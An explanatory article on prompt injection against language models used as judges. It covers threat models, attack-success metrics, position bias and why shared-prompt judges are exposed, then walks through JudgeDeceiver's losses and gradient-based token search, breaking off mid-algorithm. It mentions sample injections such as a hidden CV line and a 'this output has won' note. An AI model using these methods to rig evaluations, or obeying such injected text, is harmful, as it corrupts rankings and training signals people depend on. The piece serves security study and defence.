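# Prompt injection attacks on language models that judge and select among candidate responses

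## How a language model chooses among answers, and what an attacker controls

Companies and researchers use large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to grade text as well as write it. The model gets a question and several answers, called candidate responses, and names the best one. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM-as-a-judge, or a judge. Whoever writes one of the candidates can attack the judge through prompt injection, which means adding text meant for the judge rather than for the person who asked the question. If the attack works, the judge picks that candidate however bad it is.

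Language models became popular as judges because the alternatives were poor. Human experts are expensive and not always consistent, and automatic measures that count the words an answer shares with a reference text do badly on stories or instructions (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers with people's. The two agreed more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

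Judges now choose among candidates in several settings where being chosen is valuable. Leaderboards use them to compare the answers of competing AI models and rank the models by their wins. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N answers to one request and shows the user only the one the judge picks. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge labels which of two answers is better, and developers train a new model towards the preferred answers. AI search engines use a model to decide which of the pages they found to use in the reply. An AI agent, a model that acts through other software, chooses which tool to call by reading descriptions written by the tools' makers.

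### The prompt and the verdict

The software around a judge pastes the whole case into one string of text, the prompt. The layout below follows the template that Shi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, used in their experiments, with the wording changed:

```
Here is a question with several answers. Choose the best answer.
# Question: { q }
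# Output (a): { r1 }
# Output (b): { r2 }
# ... (up to n outputs)
Reply with one line, "Output (x) is better", and give no reasons.
```

The top line is the header instruction and the bottom line the closing instruction. Engineers call this a sandwich template, and they use it partly as a defence, since the operator's own words come last. In symbols, the judge E maps the joined string to a verdict:

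E(p_header ⊕ q ⊕ r₁ ⊕ r₂ ⊕ … ⊕ rₙ ⊕ p_trailer) = oₖ

Here q is the question, r₁ to rₙ are the candidates, p_header and p_trailer are the opening and closing instructions, ⊕ joins strings end to end, and oₖ is the one-line verdict that names candidate k.

A language model writes that line one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. In a verdict of this fixed form, only the letter in brackets, called the index token, depends on which candidate wins. An attacker can therefore win the comparison by raising the probability of one letter at that position.

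Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, had their LLM judges write a short explanation of 90 to 540 tokens before answering. They also tested typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. At the median, a 2026 LLM judge cost 37 times as much as a typed decision model, so typed decision models may well become more common.

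*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) classifies judging formats by n, the number of candidates in one prompt. In pointwise judging (n = 1), the judge scores each candidate in a separate prompt, say from 1 to 10, and software picks the highest score. In pairwise judging (n = 2), the judge compares two candidates, and in listwise judging (n > 2), it either ranks all the candidates or names a winner. The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly, since ten candidates make 45 pairs. Pointwise judging needs only one prompt per candidate, but Zheng and colleagues warned that it can miss small differences between answers and that absolute scores may shift when the operator changes the judge model. Some operators force the judge to choose between answers, some allow a tie, and some separate "both good" from "both bad".

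A pointwise prompt contains only one answer, so the attacker's added text only has to raise that answer's score. In a pairwise or listwise prompt, the judge reads other answers in the same pass, and the added text has to make it prefer the attacker's answer even when some of the others are very good.

### What counts as prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the problem to developers who join their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the reply as if a firm boundary had separated the two. The post gives an example close to judging, in which a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs and one applicant has hidden a line telling the model to drop its instructions and approve the application.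 *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes nearly the same case and points out that white text on a white page would hide the line from human readers.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, define prompt injection formally. A model's input consists of a system prompt s from the operator, a message u from the user, and data d, such as documents or web pages. The model should follow s and u but only read d. A prompt injection puts text x into u (direct injection) or into d (indirect injection), and the attacker writes x so that the model treats it as an instruction with authority. Candidate responses are data, so an attack on a judge is normally indirect. This holds even if the software pastes the candidates into the user message, because text quoted there also lacks authority in the ranking that Damianakis and Psounis draw from AI vendors' documents.

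An answer can win a comparison by honest persuasion, by exploiting the judge's taste for style, or by injection. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia. An answer that gives Canberra, and adds that people often guess Sydney because it is the larger city, persuades honestly. The added sentence is a reason that helps the person who asked as much as it helps the judge. An answer that gives Sydney in a confident tone, under neat headings and at twice the necessary length, exploits the judge's taste for style. It contains no instruction, and it might also fool a hurried human grader. An answer that gives Sydney and adds a note that the comparison is over and this output has won is an injection, because the note is about the judge's task rather than the question.

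Jailbreaking targets the model's safety training. A user who puts a forbidden request inside a story about a grandmother wants content that the model learned to refuse, and if no operator instruction forbids it, the user isn't overriding one. Sources differ on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target and an injection by how it works, so the two overlap and neither contains the other. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates them by the adversary's goal. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software security risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The distinction matters little for judges, because safety training doesn't teach a model to refuse to choose answer (b), so an attacker usually has no refusal to get around.

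The line between style and injection is less clear. A made-up reference, or a claim that nine in ten readers preferred this answer, contains no instruction but is false evidence meant to influence the verdict. Sequences found by automatic search can be even harder to classify, because they may contain no readable instruction. Damianakis and Psounis nevertheless count non-semantic sequences as an injection technique. That seems right for judges, because the text has no value to the person who asked and is there only to influence the verdict.

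### What the attacker controls and knows

In the notation above, the attacker owns one candidate, the target response rₜ, and adds an injected sequence δ to it, in front, behind, or on both sides. Writing A(rₜ, δ) for the result, Shi and colleagues state the attacker's goal as

E(p_header ⊕ q ⊕ r₁ ⊕ … ⊕ A(rₜ, δ) ⊕ … ⊕ rₙ ⊕ p_trailer) = oₜ

where oₜ is the verdict that names the target. Everything else in that string belongs to other people. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, call this a content-author attack. Their attacker cannot change the judge's instructions or its parameters, cannot tamper with messages on the way, and cannot read the competing answers. Encryption and digital signatures are no help against such a person, because the submission really does come from the author who signed it.

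The attacker knows the question and their own answer. Studies differ most on how much the attacker knows about the judge. Shi and colleagues assume the attacker has the judge's prompt template and the model itself, reasoning that evaluators publish their methods and many use models with downloadable weights. That assumption fits a public leaderboard fairly well but fits a company's private hiring tool badly. In Damianakis and Psounis, the attacker knows only what kind of application is running, not the text of its prompt.

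The attacker does not know the rival responses, how many there are, or which letter the target response will get. Most other prompt injection is easier in this respect. Someone who plants a line in an email can often guess what the model will read alongside it, but here the rival responses may not have been written yet. Because the attacker cannot test a sequence on the real prompt, the best available aim is a δ that wins on average across plausible rivals, different numbers of them, and every position. The attacker can estimate that average by generating stand-ins for the rivals, known as shadow responses.

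### Measuring success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the attack succeeds, but studies define success differently. Shi and colleagues measure how often the judge selects the target, averaged over both orders of a pair. In pairwise tests, Li and colleagues measure how often the judge fails to select a good reference answer, also averaged over both orders. The two measures are equal if the judge must choose one of the two candidates, but the second is higher if the judge may declare a tie or sometimes gives an unusable reply. With more than two candidates, Li and colleagues count only the trials in which the target ranks first.

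Their pointwise ASR instead takes the change in the judge's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, subtracts the change in the answer's quality according to a separate measure, and counts any positive remainder as a success. The subtraction is meant to avoid counting real improvements to the answer as part of the attack's effect. An injection that raises an answer's score from 2 to 3 out of 10 therefore succeeds, although the answer would still lose to any decent rival. On machine translation, one combination of handwritten tricks reached 94.55% on this pointwise measure and 51.06% on the pairwise one, and at least part of that gap comes from the different definitions of success.

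An ASR also needs a baseline, the rate at which the judge picks the target answer without an injection. *LongPIBench* (2026), a test set for injections in long documents, notes that a nonzero baseline reflects normal variation in a model's outputs and is not evidence of a successful attack. Experimenters try to keep the baseline low by choosing bad answers as targets. Shi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write wrong, malicious or absurd answers and used the least suitable one for each question. On questions from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat tasks, one of their judges, Openchat-3.5, chose these answers in 0.5% of trials, while Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, chose them in 31%.

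When the same researchers added a plain handwritten instruction to the bad answers, Llama-2-7B chose them in 23.5% of trials. Compared with the baseline, the instruction appears not to have made the model choose the bad answers more often, and may have made it choose them slightly less often. Without the baseline, the result would look like an attack that works almost one time in four.

### Position bias and the position swap

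A baseline of 31% for absurd answers is strange, but it may be due to position bias, the tendency to choose an answer by its place in the prompt and ignore its content. On five of the ten questions, Llama-2-7B's baseline was between 46% and 51%, about what a judge would produce if it chose by position alone.

In the extreme case, a judge always picks the first answer. If an experimenter runs 100 pairs, each in both orders, the target wins all 100 comparisons in which it comes first and loses all 100 in which it comes second. Its ASR is 50%, as it would be for any target, with or without an injection. A judge that follows the injection in half of the pairs, whatever the order, and picks the competing answer in the rest because it is better also gives an ASR of 50%, but in this case the injection caused the wins.

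| Judge | Target wins when first | Target wins when second | ASR | Baseline | PAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always picks the first answer | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Follows the injection in half of the pairs | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The last column is the positional attack consistency (PAC), the share of pairs in which the target wins in both orders. PAC and ASR are closely tied when the judge has to pick one of two answers. A pair that the target wins both ways adds fully to both measures, and a pair that it wins one way only adds half to the ASR and nothing to the PAC. So

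ASR = PAC + ½ × (share of pairs won in exactly one order)

and doubling the gap between the two rates shows how much of the result hung on the order. For the plain instruction on Llama-2-7B, the PAC was 0.2%. Almost every win came from a pair that the target lost when the answers changed places, and such pairs made up about 47% of the total. JudgeDeceiver, the automatic attack that Shi and colleagues introduce in the same paper, had an ASR of 90.8% and a PAC of 83.4% against another small model, Mistral-7B. By the same arithmetic the target won both ways in about 83 pairs of every 100, split 15, and lost fewer than 2 outright.

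Position bias in real judges varies by year and model. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues had judges compare pairs of very similar answers and found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in 23.8% and favoured the first answer in 75%. By October 2026, newer LLM judges showed much less bias. Lukassen and colleagues counted how many more verdicts changed when the answers were reordered than when the same prompt was repeated. The difference was at most 6 in 100 for five LLM judges of 2026, against 37 and 21 for two older ones. All eight typed decision models still had the bias, at up to 24 in 100.

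Some LLM judges still favour an answer because of its position. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins departs from one half in 21 judges. The values ranged from 0.002 to 0.192, and at the highest, one of the two positions won about 69% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.041, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the same model strongly favoured the second position when comparing summaries. Among 908 comparisons with signs of bias, the second position won in both orders 794 times and the first position once. A judge with little bias on one task can therefore have a strong bias on another. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found position bias in listwise judging, where it was largest for judges that wrote out the ranking directly.

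A position swap, in which the operator runs each comparison again with the candidates in the other order, can reveal a judge's position bias. Repeating the test in the same order does not, because, as Norman and colleagues point out, a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent from run to run. Zheng and colleagues proposed a cautious rule for using the two verdicts, under which a candidate wins only if the judge picks it both times, and any other result is a tie. The rule doubles the number of calls, but it also makes attacks harder, because an injection that works from only one position now produces a tie. An injection's PAC is the share of pairs it wins under this rule.

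## Why judges that read the candidates are exposed: the argument from how they are built

To win in both orders, an injection has to move the verdict further than the quality of the answers and their positions do. There is a general argument that such text should exist for most judges, whichever model the operator picks. It has five premises:

1. The operator's instructions and the candidates reach the model as one sequence of tokens, with no enforced boundary between them.
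2. Developers train the model to follow instructions that it reads.
3. The verdict hangs on one index token.
4. The authors of the candidates gain from winning.
5. Usually nothing outside the judge checks the verdict.

If all five premises hold, some authors have a motive and a means to change the verdict, and probably nobody will notice. The argument doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, and each premise is open to objections.

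### One sequence, no enforced boundary

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, measured how well models tell instructions from material they should only process. They took a task, such as classifying the sentiment of a text, and added an unrelated request, such as asking for the name for a group of crows. If the word "murder" turns up in the reply, the model has followed the request. Each request appeared once among the instructions, where the model should follow it, and once inside the text, where it should not. The score is

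separation = (requests followed among the instructions but not in the data) ÷ (requests followed among the instructions)

On 9,160 such cases, nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13.3% (Phi-3-mini) and 73.2% (Gemma-2B). Better prompts helped some of them a great deal. GPT-4's score rose from 20.8% to 95.3% when the researchers put the task and the data in labelled blocks and told the model to obey only the task block, but it still followed hundreds of requests in the data. GPT-4 had also helped to write the test, which may have raised its score. Fine-tuning raised the average of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but the share of legitimate requests they carried out fell from 67.8% to 50%.

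Newer models still misplace the boundary even when there is no attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) asked 20 models to edit a pasted text that had a casual remark from the user on the line below it. Claude Opus 4.8 worked the remark into the edited text in 19% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 29% and GPT-5.6-sol in 32%. Markers around the pasted text cut these rates to 2%, 3% and 12%. When the prompt also told the models to leave out anything outside the markers, all three rates fell to zero.

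That zero is the best evidence against the premise, because it suggests that current frontier models can keep to a boundary if the operator marks and explains it. But a judge is harder to protect, because an attacker writes text to be obeyed, while the remarks in this test asked for nothing. The test's markers also carried a suffix that did not occur in the pasted text, while the labels in a judge's template, such as "Output (b)", are easy to guess and copy. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters, role labels and warnings useful engineering practices that "do not create a hard security boundary".

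The way a text sounds may also influence a model more than the way it is labeled. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers to read from a model's internal activations which source it assigns to a piece of text. They then tagged ordinary user messages as tool output, which models should read but never treat as instructions. In four open models, the classifiers still gave a 76% to 88% probability that the text came from the user. This probability also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the injected command succeeded 2% of the time when it registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most. Ye and colleagues did not test judges, but a judge might similarly mistake a candidate written in the operator's voice for text from the operator.

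Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that training can never guarantee a boundary in models of the usual design. Suppose a detector has to tell from the model's internal representation whether a piece of text is trusted, and that both kinds are equally common. Even the best possible detector errs with probability

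P(error) = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical representations and 1 if the two never overlap. The overlap is certain at the input, where the same word always becomes the same vector. For deeper layers, Pant and colleagues assume it. They add that untrusted text has to influence the output, or the model could not use it, and that anyone can reword a text in endlessly many ways while training covers only finitely many. Good behaviour in training therefore guarantees nothing about the remaining wordings.

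The proof shows only that training does not guarantee that the model will behave correctly on a particular wording. It concludes that the model fails on that wording, which does not follow. In the researchers' test, two small models refused the harmful request under all five injections tried. The theorem is also about decisions such as refusals and tool permissions, so applying it to a judge's verdicts requires a further argument.

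The theorem does not cover models built to separate the two kinds of text. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds such models by rotating the vector of every data token by 90 degrees, so that the same word has a different vector as data than as an instruction. Across six models, this raised separation scores by 12 to 44 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning with labelled blocks, without any training on attacks. Average injection success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test set, but only from 45% to 36% on another.

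The missing boundary is therefore a design choice that developers could change. Even then, a judge would remain partly exposed, because its verdict has to depend on what the candidates contain. With perfect labelling, the model could recognise that a note inside answer (b) is not an order, but it would still be weighing an answer that includes the note.

### Models trained to obey

A judge model must follow instructions, because the operator's request to compare the answers is itself an instruction. But training a model to follow instructions may also make it obey those in the text it is supposed to evaluate, and more capable models sometimes do worse at keeping the two apart. In a 2024 test of how well models separate instructions from data, GPT-4 scored below GPT-3.5 before the researchers improved the prompts. Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models score better because they struggle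 to do two tasks at once, whereas large models can carry out both the assigned task and the injected one.

In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with harmless distractions. They hid three stray notes, such as a reminder about output format, in a text that the model had to translate, edit or otherwise process. A model passed only if it did the task properly and ignored all three notes. In the Qwen3 family, the pass rate without reasoning first fell from 66% for the smallest model to 38% for the largest. Reasoning made the small and medium models worse but helped three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. None of the proprietary models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, was fully robust.

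In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) distinguish two failures in judges that rank search passages: the model does not separate a passage from instructions inside it, and it does not keep to the original criteria when instructions conflict. One of their injections replaced the judge's task with finding a marked passage. Another kept the task but redefined relevance so that the marked passage counted as the most relevant. In pairwise comparisons on one dataset, the redefinition reversed 27% of Qwen3-8B's preferences and all of GPT-4.1-mini's. Qian and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more vulnerable, but the same injection reversed 92% of preferences in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and only 71% in the 27-billion-parameter version.

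Developers can also train models to ignore instructions in the wrong place. Su and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for ignoring the notes during training. Its pass rate rose from 54% to 66% when the task and the text came in one message, and from 60% to 75.5% when the task came in the system prompt. Its ability to follow legitimate instructions did not decline. Some frontier judges now resist fixed handwritten injections, so the premise describes a tendency that training can weaken.

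It is less clear how far that resistance carries over to new attacks. Ye and colleagues argue that resistant models have mostly memorised what known attacks look like, and that attacks with unfamiliar wording will succeed. Their measurements support this for open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, but it remains a conjecture for larger ones.

### One token decides

To make a judge pick the worse of two responses, an attacker only has to change one token of its output, and the resulting verdict looks like any other. By contrast, an agent that leaks a file has to carry out several steps, and a filter can learn to recognise a request to upload passwords.

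This is less true of judges that write an explanation first. Their index token also depends on the explanation, so the injection has to keep influencing the judge through a few hundred tokens of comparison, and a person who reads the explanation may notice odd reasoning. However, the model writes the explanation after reading the injection, and reasoning had mixed effects on the Qwen3 models, so explanations are not a reliable safeguard. Typed decision models don't write explanations, so they lack this safeguard.

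### Authors with a motive and verdicts without a check

Authors who compete for leaderboard places, visitors or users gain directly from being chosen. Shi and colleagues also consider attackers who want to damage a model that someone else is training on the judge's preferences. Adding a few words to a submission takes almost no effort. But if the injection is readable, it is evidence of cheating, and a leaderboard can disqualify the entry.

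When the operator's own model writes every candidate, as in ordinary best-of-N sampling, no outside author gains from having a candidate selected. A candidate could still repeat an injection from a web page the model consulted.

The typical workflow that Al Masoud and colleagues describe extracts the verdict from the judge's output. The operator can then validate the judge by comparing it with human graders, checking its consistency between runs, and testing it for bias and robustness. These checks measure how good the judge is on average and may miss one manipulated verdict among thousands.

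An agent's operator can use a separate program to block every upload to an unknown address, whatever the model decides, but a judge's operator often has no comparable safeguard. No fixed rule can settle which of two essays is better, and an operator who had one would not need a judge. This argument is weaker for tasks with checkable answers, because software can run a program against tests or compare a sum with the known result. The claim that judges usually lack an independent check also rests on descriptions of how people build these systems rather than a count of systems in use.

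### What "regardless of the rivals" means

Shi and colleagues write that JudgeDeceiver makes the judge choose the target "no matter what other candidate responses are". No experiment could establish this literally, since there is no end to the possible rivals. It helps to separate two claims:

- For every set of rivals, there is some injected sequence that wins.
- There is one injected sequence, fixed in advance, that wins against every set of rivals within some range.

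An attacker who cannot see the rivals needs the second claim, and a simple model shows what the range might be. Let the judge give each candidate i a score sᵢ, and let it turn the scores into probabilities for the index tokens with the softmax function, which language models use for every token they write. Suppose the injection adds a fixed amount D to the target's score and leaves the others alone. With n candidates,

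P(target wins) = e^(sₜ + D) ÷ (e^(sₜ + D) + Σ e^(sⱼ))

where the sum runs over the n − 1 rivals. Now let M be the largest lead that any rival has over the target before the attack.

Under greedy decoding, in which the judge always outputs the most probable token, the target wins whenever D is greater than M. The number of rivals makes no difference, since a target that beats the strongest rival beats the rest too. If the judge instead samples the token at random according to the probabilities, every extra rival takes a share, and

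P(target wins) ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × e^(M − D))

with equality in the worst case, where every rival leads by exactly M.

If M = 3 and D = 6, each rival is about 20 times as likely to win as the target before the attack (e³ ≈ 20). The injection multiplies the target's odds against each rival by about 403 (e⁶), which makes the target about 20 times as likely to win as any rival.

| Candidates (n) | Sampled win rate, no injection | Sampled win rate, D = 6 | Greedy decoding, D = 6 |
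| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.7% | 95% | wins |
| 5 | 1.2% | 83% | wins |
| 10 | 0.6% | 69% | wins |
| 21 | 0.2% | 50% | wins |

Adding rivals gives only weak protection, because the shift the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of their number. To win 95% of the time under sampling, the target needs a D of about 7.3 against four rivals and about 10.5 against 99.

So "regardless of the rivals" can only mean "against all rivals whose lead is at most M, for some M smaller than D". The attacker can estimate M from shadow responses, but will underestimate it if the real rivals are much better than the shadow ones.

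This simplified model's weakest assumption is that D stays the same when the other candidates change. A real judge processes the injection together with the other candidates, so D could depend on what those candidates contain, how many there are and the target's position. If position bias makes the most favoured position worth B more than the least favoured, D must exceed M + B to guarantee that the target wins from any position.

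Shi and colleagues' results suggest that D does vary. They optimised a sequence for Mistral-7B on sets of four candidates, then tested it on sets of different sizes under greedy decoding. The ASR (how often the judge chose the target) was 98% to 100% with two, three or four candidates and 79% with five. If D were constant, the ASR could still fall somewhat, since a fifth candidate might be an unusually strong rival, but such a sudden drop would be unlikely. One possible explanation is that the sequence was never optimised to make the judge output the fifth index token. If the target appeared equally often in each position and lost only in the fifth, its ASR would be 80%. When they optimised the sequence on sets of five, the ASR with five candidates was at least 99%.

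The format of the verdict also matters. Qian and colleagues' task-replacing injection told the judge to output the letter A or B for the marked passage. On GPT-4.1-mini, it reversed 98% of pairwise preferences but put the passage first in only 59% of listwise rankings, where a single letter is not a valid answer. The injection that redefined relevance fits any format, and it succeeded in 100% of pairwise comparisons and 99.9% of listwise rankings.

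### The ceiling on pointwise scores

In pointwise judging, the same shift runs into the end of the scale. If the judge scores answers from 1 to 10, the attacked answer gets

injected score = min(10, sₜ + D)

and no D, however large, brings it above 10. A rival that honestly earns a 10 ties with it. In a pairwise or listwise prompt there is no such limit, because the injection can make the judge name the target even over a perfect rival.

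How much a top score helps the attacker depends on how often honest answers also get one and how the software breaks ties. Suppose each of four rivals has a 20% chance of an honest 10, independently of the others, and the injection always produces a 10. The attacker's response wins outright 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If the software breaks ties at random, it wins 67% of the time overall. If the judge almost never gives an honest answer a 10, the attacker's response wins nearly every time.

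Some software avoids ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge gives to each. The maximum is still 10, but an injected answer that averages 9.9 now beats an excellent honest answer that averages 9.4, so removing ties can remove much of the protection. Pointwise judging also makes attacks easier to prepare. The prompt contains no rival answers that the attacker hasn't seen, so the text around an injected sequence is almost the same in the real case as in the attacker's tests.

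### Two attackers, and a judge that penalises injections

If two candidates in one prompt both carry an injection, only one can win, so the guarantee must exclude rivals that carry injections. In the model, the attacker with the higher sum of score and shift is more likely to win. If the two shifts are equal, they cancel out, and the better answer is again more likely to win.

The honest candidates do badly either way. If two of five candidates are equally poor answers with D = 6 and the other three are honest answers that lead by 3, then under sampling each attacker wins about 47% of the time and the three honest answers together win the remaining 7%. An honest author who expects attackers therefore has a reason to inject too. This model may well be wrong about such contests, since two contradictory claims to have won could weaken each other or lead the judge to discount both.

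The other hard case is a judge that recognises the injection and counts it against the candidate, which makes D negative. A good answer that leads a single rival by 2 wins 88% of sampled comparisons without an injection, but only 12% with a D of −4. A bad answer loses little, because its chance of winning was already small. The penalty therefore will not deter people who submit bad answers, who have the most reason to cheat, unless the operator also bans them or removes their entries.

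All five premises can be true of this judge even though the attack backfires. The instructions and the candidates still share one sequence, the model still follows instructions, and one token still decides the verdict. The argument from construction therefore shows that an author's text can move the verdict, but not in which direction or how far.

A penalty also works only if the judge recognises the injection and blames the right candidate. An optimised injection may contain nothing that looks like an instruction. To blame the right candidate, the judge must know where one text ends and the next begins, and Panthi and colleagues found that frontier models sometimes get this wrong when nothing marks the boundary.

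## How the JudgeDeceiver attack computes a winning sequence

An injection that contains no recognisable instruction is hard for a judge to penalise but also hard for a person to write, so JudgeDeceiver searches for one automatically. The attacker starts with a question, a bad answer to it and a judge whose weights are available for download. The search produces a short string of tokens to attach to the answer.

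Since the attacker cannot see the rival responses, their number or the target's position, Shi and colleagues replace the real comparison with M practice comparisons. They look for the sequence δ that maximises

∏ᵢ E(o_tᵢ | p_header ⊕ q ⊕ s₁⁽ⁱ⁾ ⊕ … ⊕ A(rₜ, δ) ⊕ … ⊕ sₘ⁽ⁱ⁾ ⊕ p_trailer), for i = 1 to M

Here E(o | prompt) is the probability that the judge outputs the verdict o, and the s⁽ⁱ⁾ are the shadow responses in practice set i. The target is at position tᵢ in that set, and o_tᵢ is the verdict that names the target.

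Multiplying the probabilities favours sequences that never fail badly more than averaging does. This suits an attacker who gets only one real comparison. Suppose one sequence gives the target a 99% chance in two practice comparisons and 1% in a third, while another gives it 60% in all three. The first has the higher average, 66% against 60%, but its product is below 0.01, against 0.22 for the second. If each comparison has two candidates and the judge always outputs the most probable token, the target wins all three comparisons with the second sequence and only two with the first.

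### Making the shadow responses

Shi and colleagues wrote a prompt asking for a concise and accurate answer, and had GPT-4 reword it in four ways. A language model (GPT-3.5 in the first version of the paper, from March 2024) then answered the target question once with each of the five prompts. The researchers wanted every one of these shadow responses to be better than the target response, because a sequence that only beats worse answers would be useless in a real comparison.

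Rewording the prompt is easy but may not add much variety. All five prompts ask for a short, correct answer, so the shadow responses are probably similar in length and tone. The real competing responses may include long, heavily formatted answers from much stronger models.

Each practice set consists of the target response and some shadow responses drawn at random. With a single set, the search could settle on a sequence that relies on a quirk of those texts, such as an odd phrase in one of them. In the simple model above, the shift D would be large against those shadow responses and small against others. A quirk is less likely to recur in several sets, so a sequence that wins in all of them is more likely to win against responses not used in the search.

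The attacker has the judge's template and the real question, so only the rival responses need stand-ins. Shi and colleagues run a separate search for each pair of question and target response. The resulting sequence should therefore work against many sets of rivals, but not necessarily on other questions. Cheating on all 80 MT-Bench questions might take 80 searches.

### The three losses

Optimisers usually minimise a loss, a number that falls as the result improves. Taking the negative logarithm of the product above turns it into a sum of losses, one for each practice comparison. Shi and colleagues build each loss from three parts.

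The **target-aligned generation loss** covers the whole verdict sentence:

L_aligned = −log E(oₜ | x, δ) = −Σⱼ log E(Tⱼ | x, δ, T₁, …, Tⱼ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt without the injected sequence, and T₁, T₂ and so on are the tokens of the verdict. The loss is zero if the judge is certain to write exactly this verdict. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the probability is 50% and 4.6 if it is 1%.

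Optimising the whole sentence is useful even though only the index token decides who wins. A string of strange tokens could otherwise make the judge write something other than a verdict, and the software would then find no winner. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem with jailbreaks. If the attacker optimises only for a first word of agreement, the search may find text that makes the model agree to some other request. The paper's attack therefore optimises for an opening phrase that also repeats the harmful request.

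The **target-enhancement loss** covers the index token alone:

L_enhancement = −log E(t | x, δ)

where t is the letter or number that names the target. The index token is also part of the verdict sentence, so it already contributes one term to the first loss. If pₖ is its probability at its place in the sentence, and the pⱼ are the probabilities of the other tokens, then

L_aligned + α × L_enhancement = −(1 + α) × log pₖ − Σⱼ log pⱼ

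On this reading, the enhancement loss multiplies the index token's weight by 1 + α and leaves the weight of the other words unchanged. Shi and colleagues say this loss makes the attack more robust when the target changes position. That is plausible, because the index token is the only part of the verdict that changes with position.

The **adversarial perplexity loss** measures how unnatural the injected sequence is:

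L_perplexity = −(1 ÷ l) × Σⱼ log E(Tⱼ | x_before, T₁, …, Tⱼ₋₁)

Here the Tⱼ are the l tokens of the injected sequence, and x_before is everything in the prompt that precedes it. The loss is the average surprise per token, so it is low for fluent text that continues naturally from the target response and high for a jumble of symbols. Minimizing it is meant to get the sequence past filters that reject garbled text. The probabilities come from the judge model, so a filter built on another model might score the same sequence differently.

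The attack minimises the weighted sum

L_total = L_aligned + α × L_enhancement + β × L_perplexity

added up over the practice sets. In their tests against detectors, Shi and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0.1. The weight on perplexity has to be small because fluency competes with the other two aims: it rules out some of the tokens that would move the verdict most.

The March 2024 version had a third weight, on L_aligned, and used the exponential of the average surprise. The extra weight was unnecessary, because multiplying all three weights by the same number does not change which sequence is best. The exponential matters more, because an average surprise of 8 would have added 2,981 to the sum before weighting, compared with 8 in the later version. Unless its weight were tiny, the perplexity loss would have far outweighed the other two losses while the sequence was still garbled.

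### Searching through tokens

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a common size for small models in 2023, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Even changing a single token in one of these sequences allows 640,000 swaps, and running the judge on each would take far too long. The attacker therefore needs a quick way to estimate which swaps are worth trying.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to make that guess while attacking programs that sort news stories by topic. A one-hot vector represents a token as a list with one entry for each item in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else. A language model multiplies this list by its table of word vectors, so the loss changes smoothly as the entries change, although only lists with a single 1 correspond to real text. The gradient g contains the slope of the loss for each entry.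 Swapping token a for token b lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1, so

estimated change in loss = g_b − g_a

One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every possible swap at every place in the sequence. Testing the swaps directly would take one forward pass per swap.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two tokens, which is rarely true because a swap is a large jump. *AutoPrompt* (2020) therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist k promising tokens. It was also an early example of searching for trigger words that work across many inputs.

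Zou and colleagues developed this into greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the search that JudgeDeceiver uses. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient at every place in the sequence.
2. At each place, shortlist the K tokens with the most negative gradients.
3. Make B copies of the sequence. In each copy, pick a place at random and replace its token with a random one from that place's shortlist.
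4. Compute the true loss of every copy and keep the copy with the lowest.

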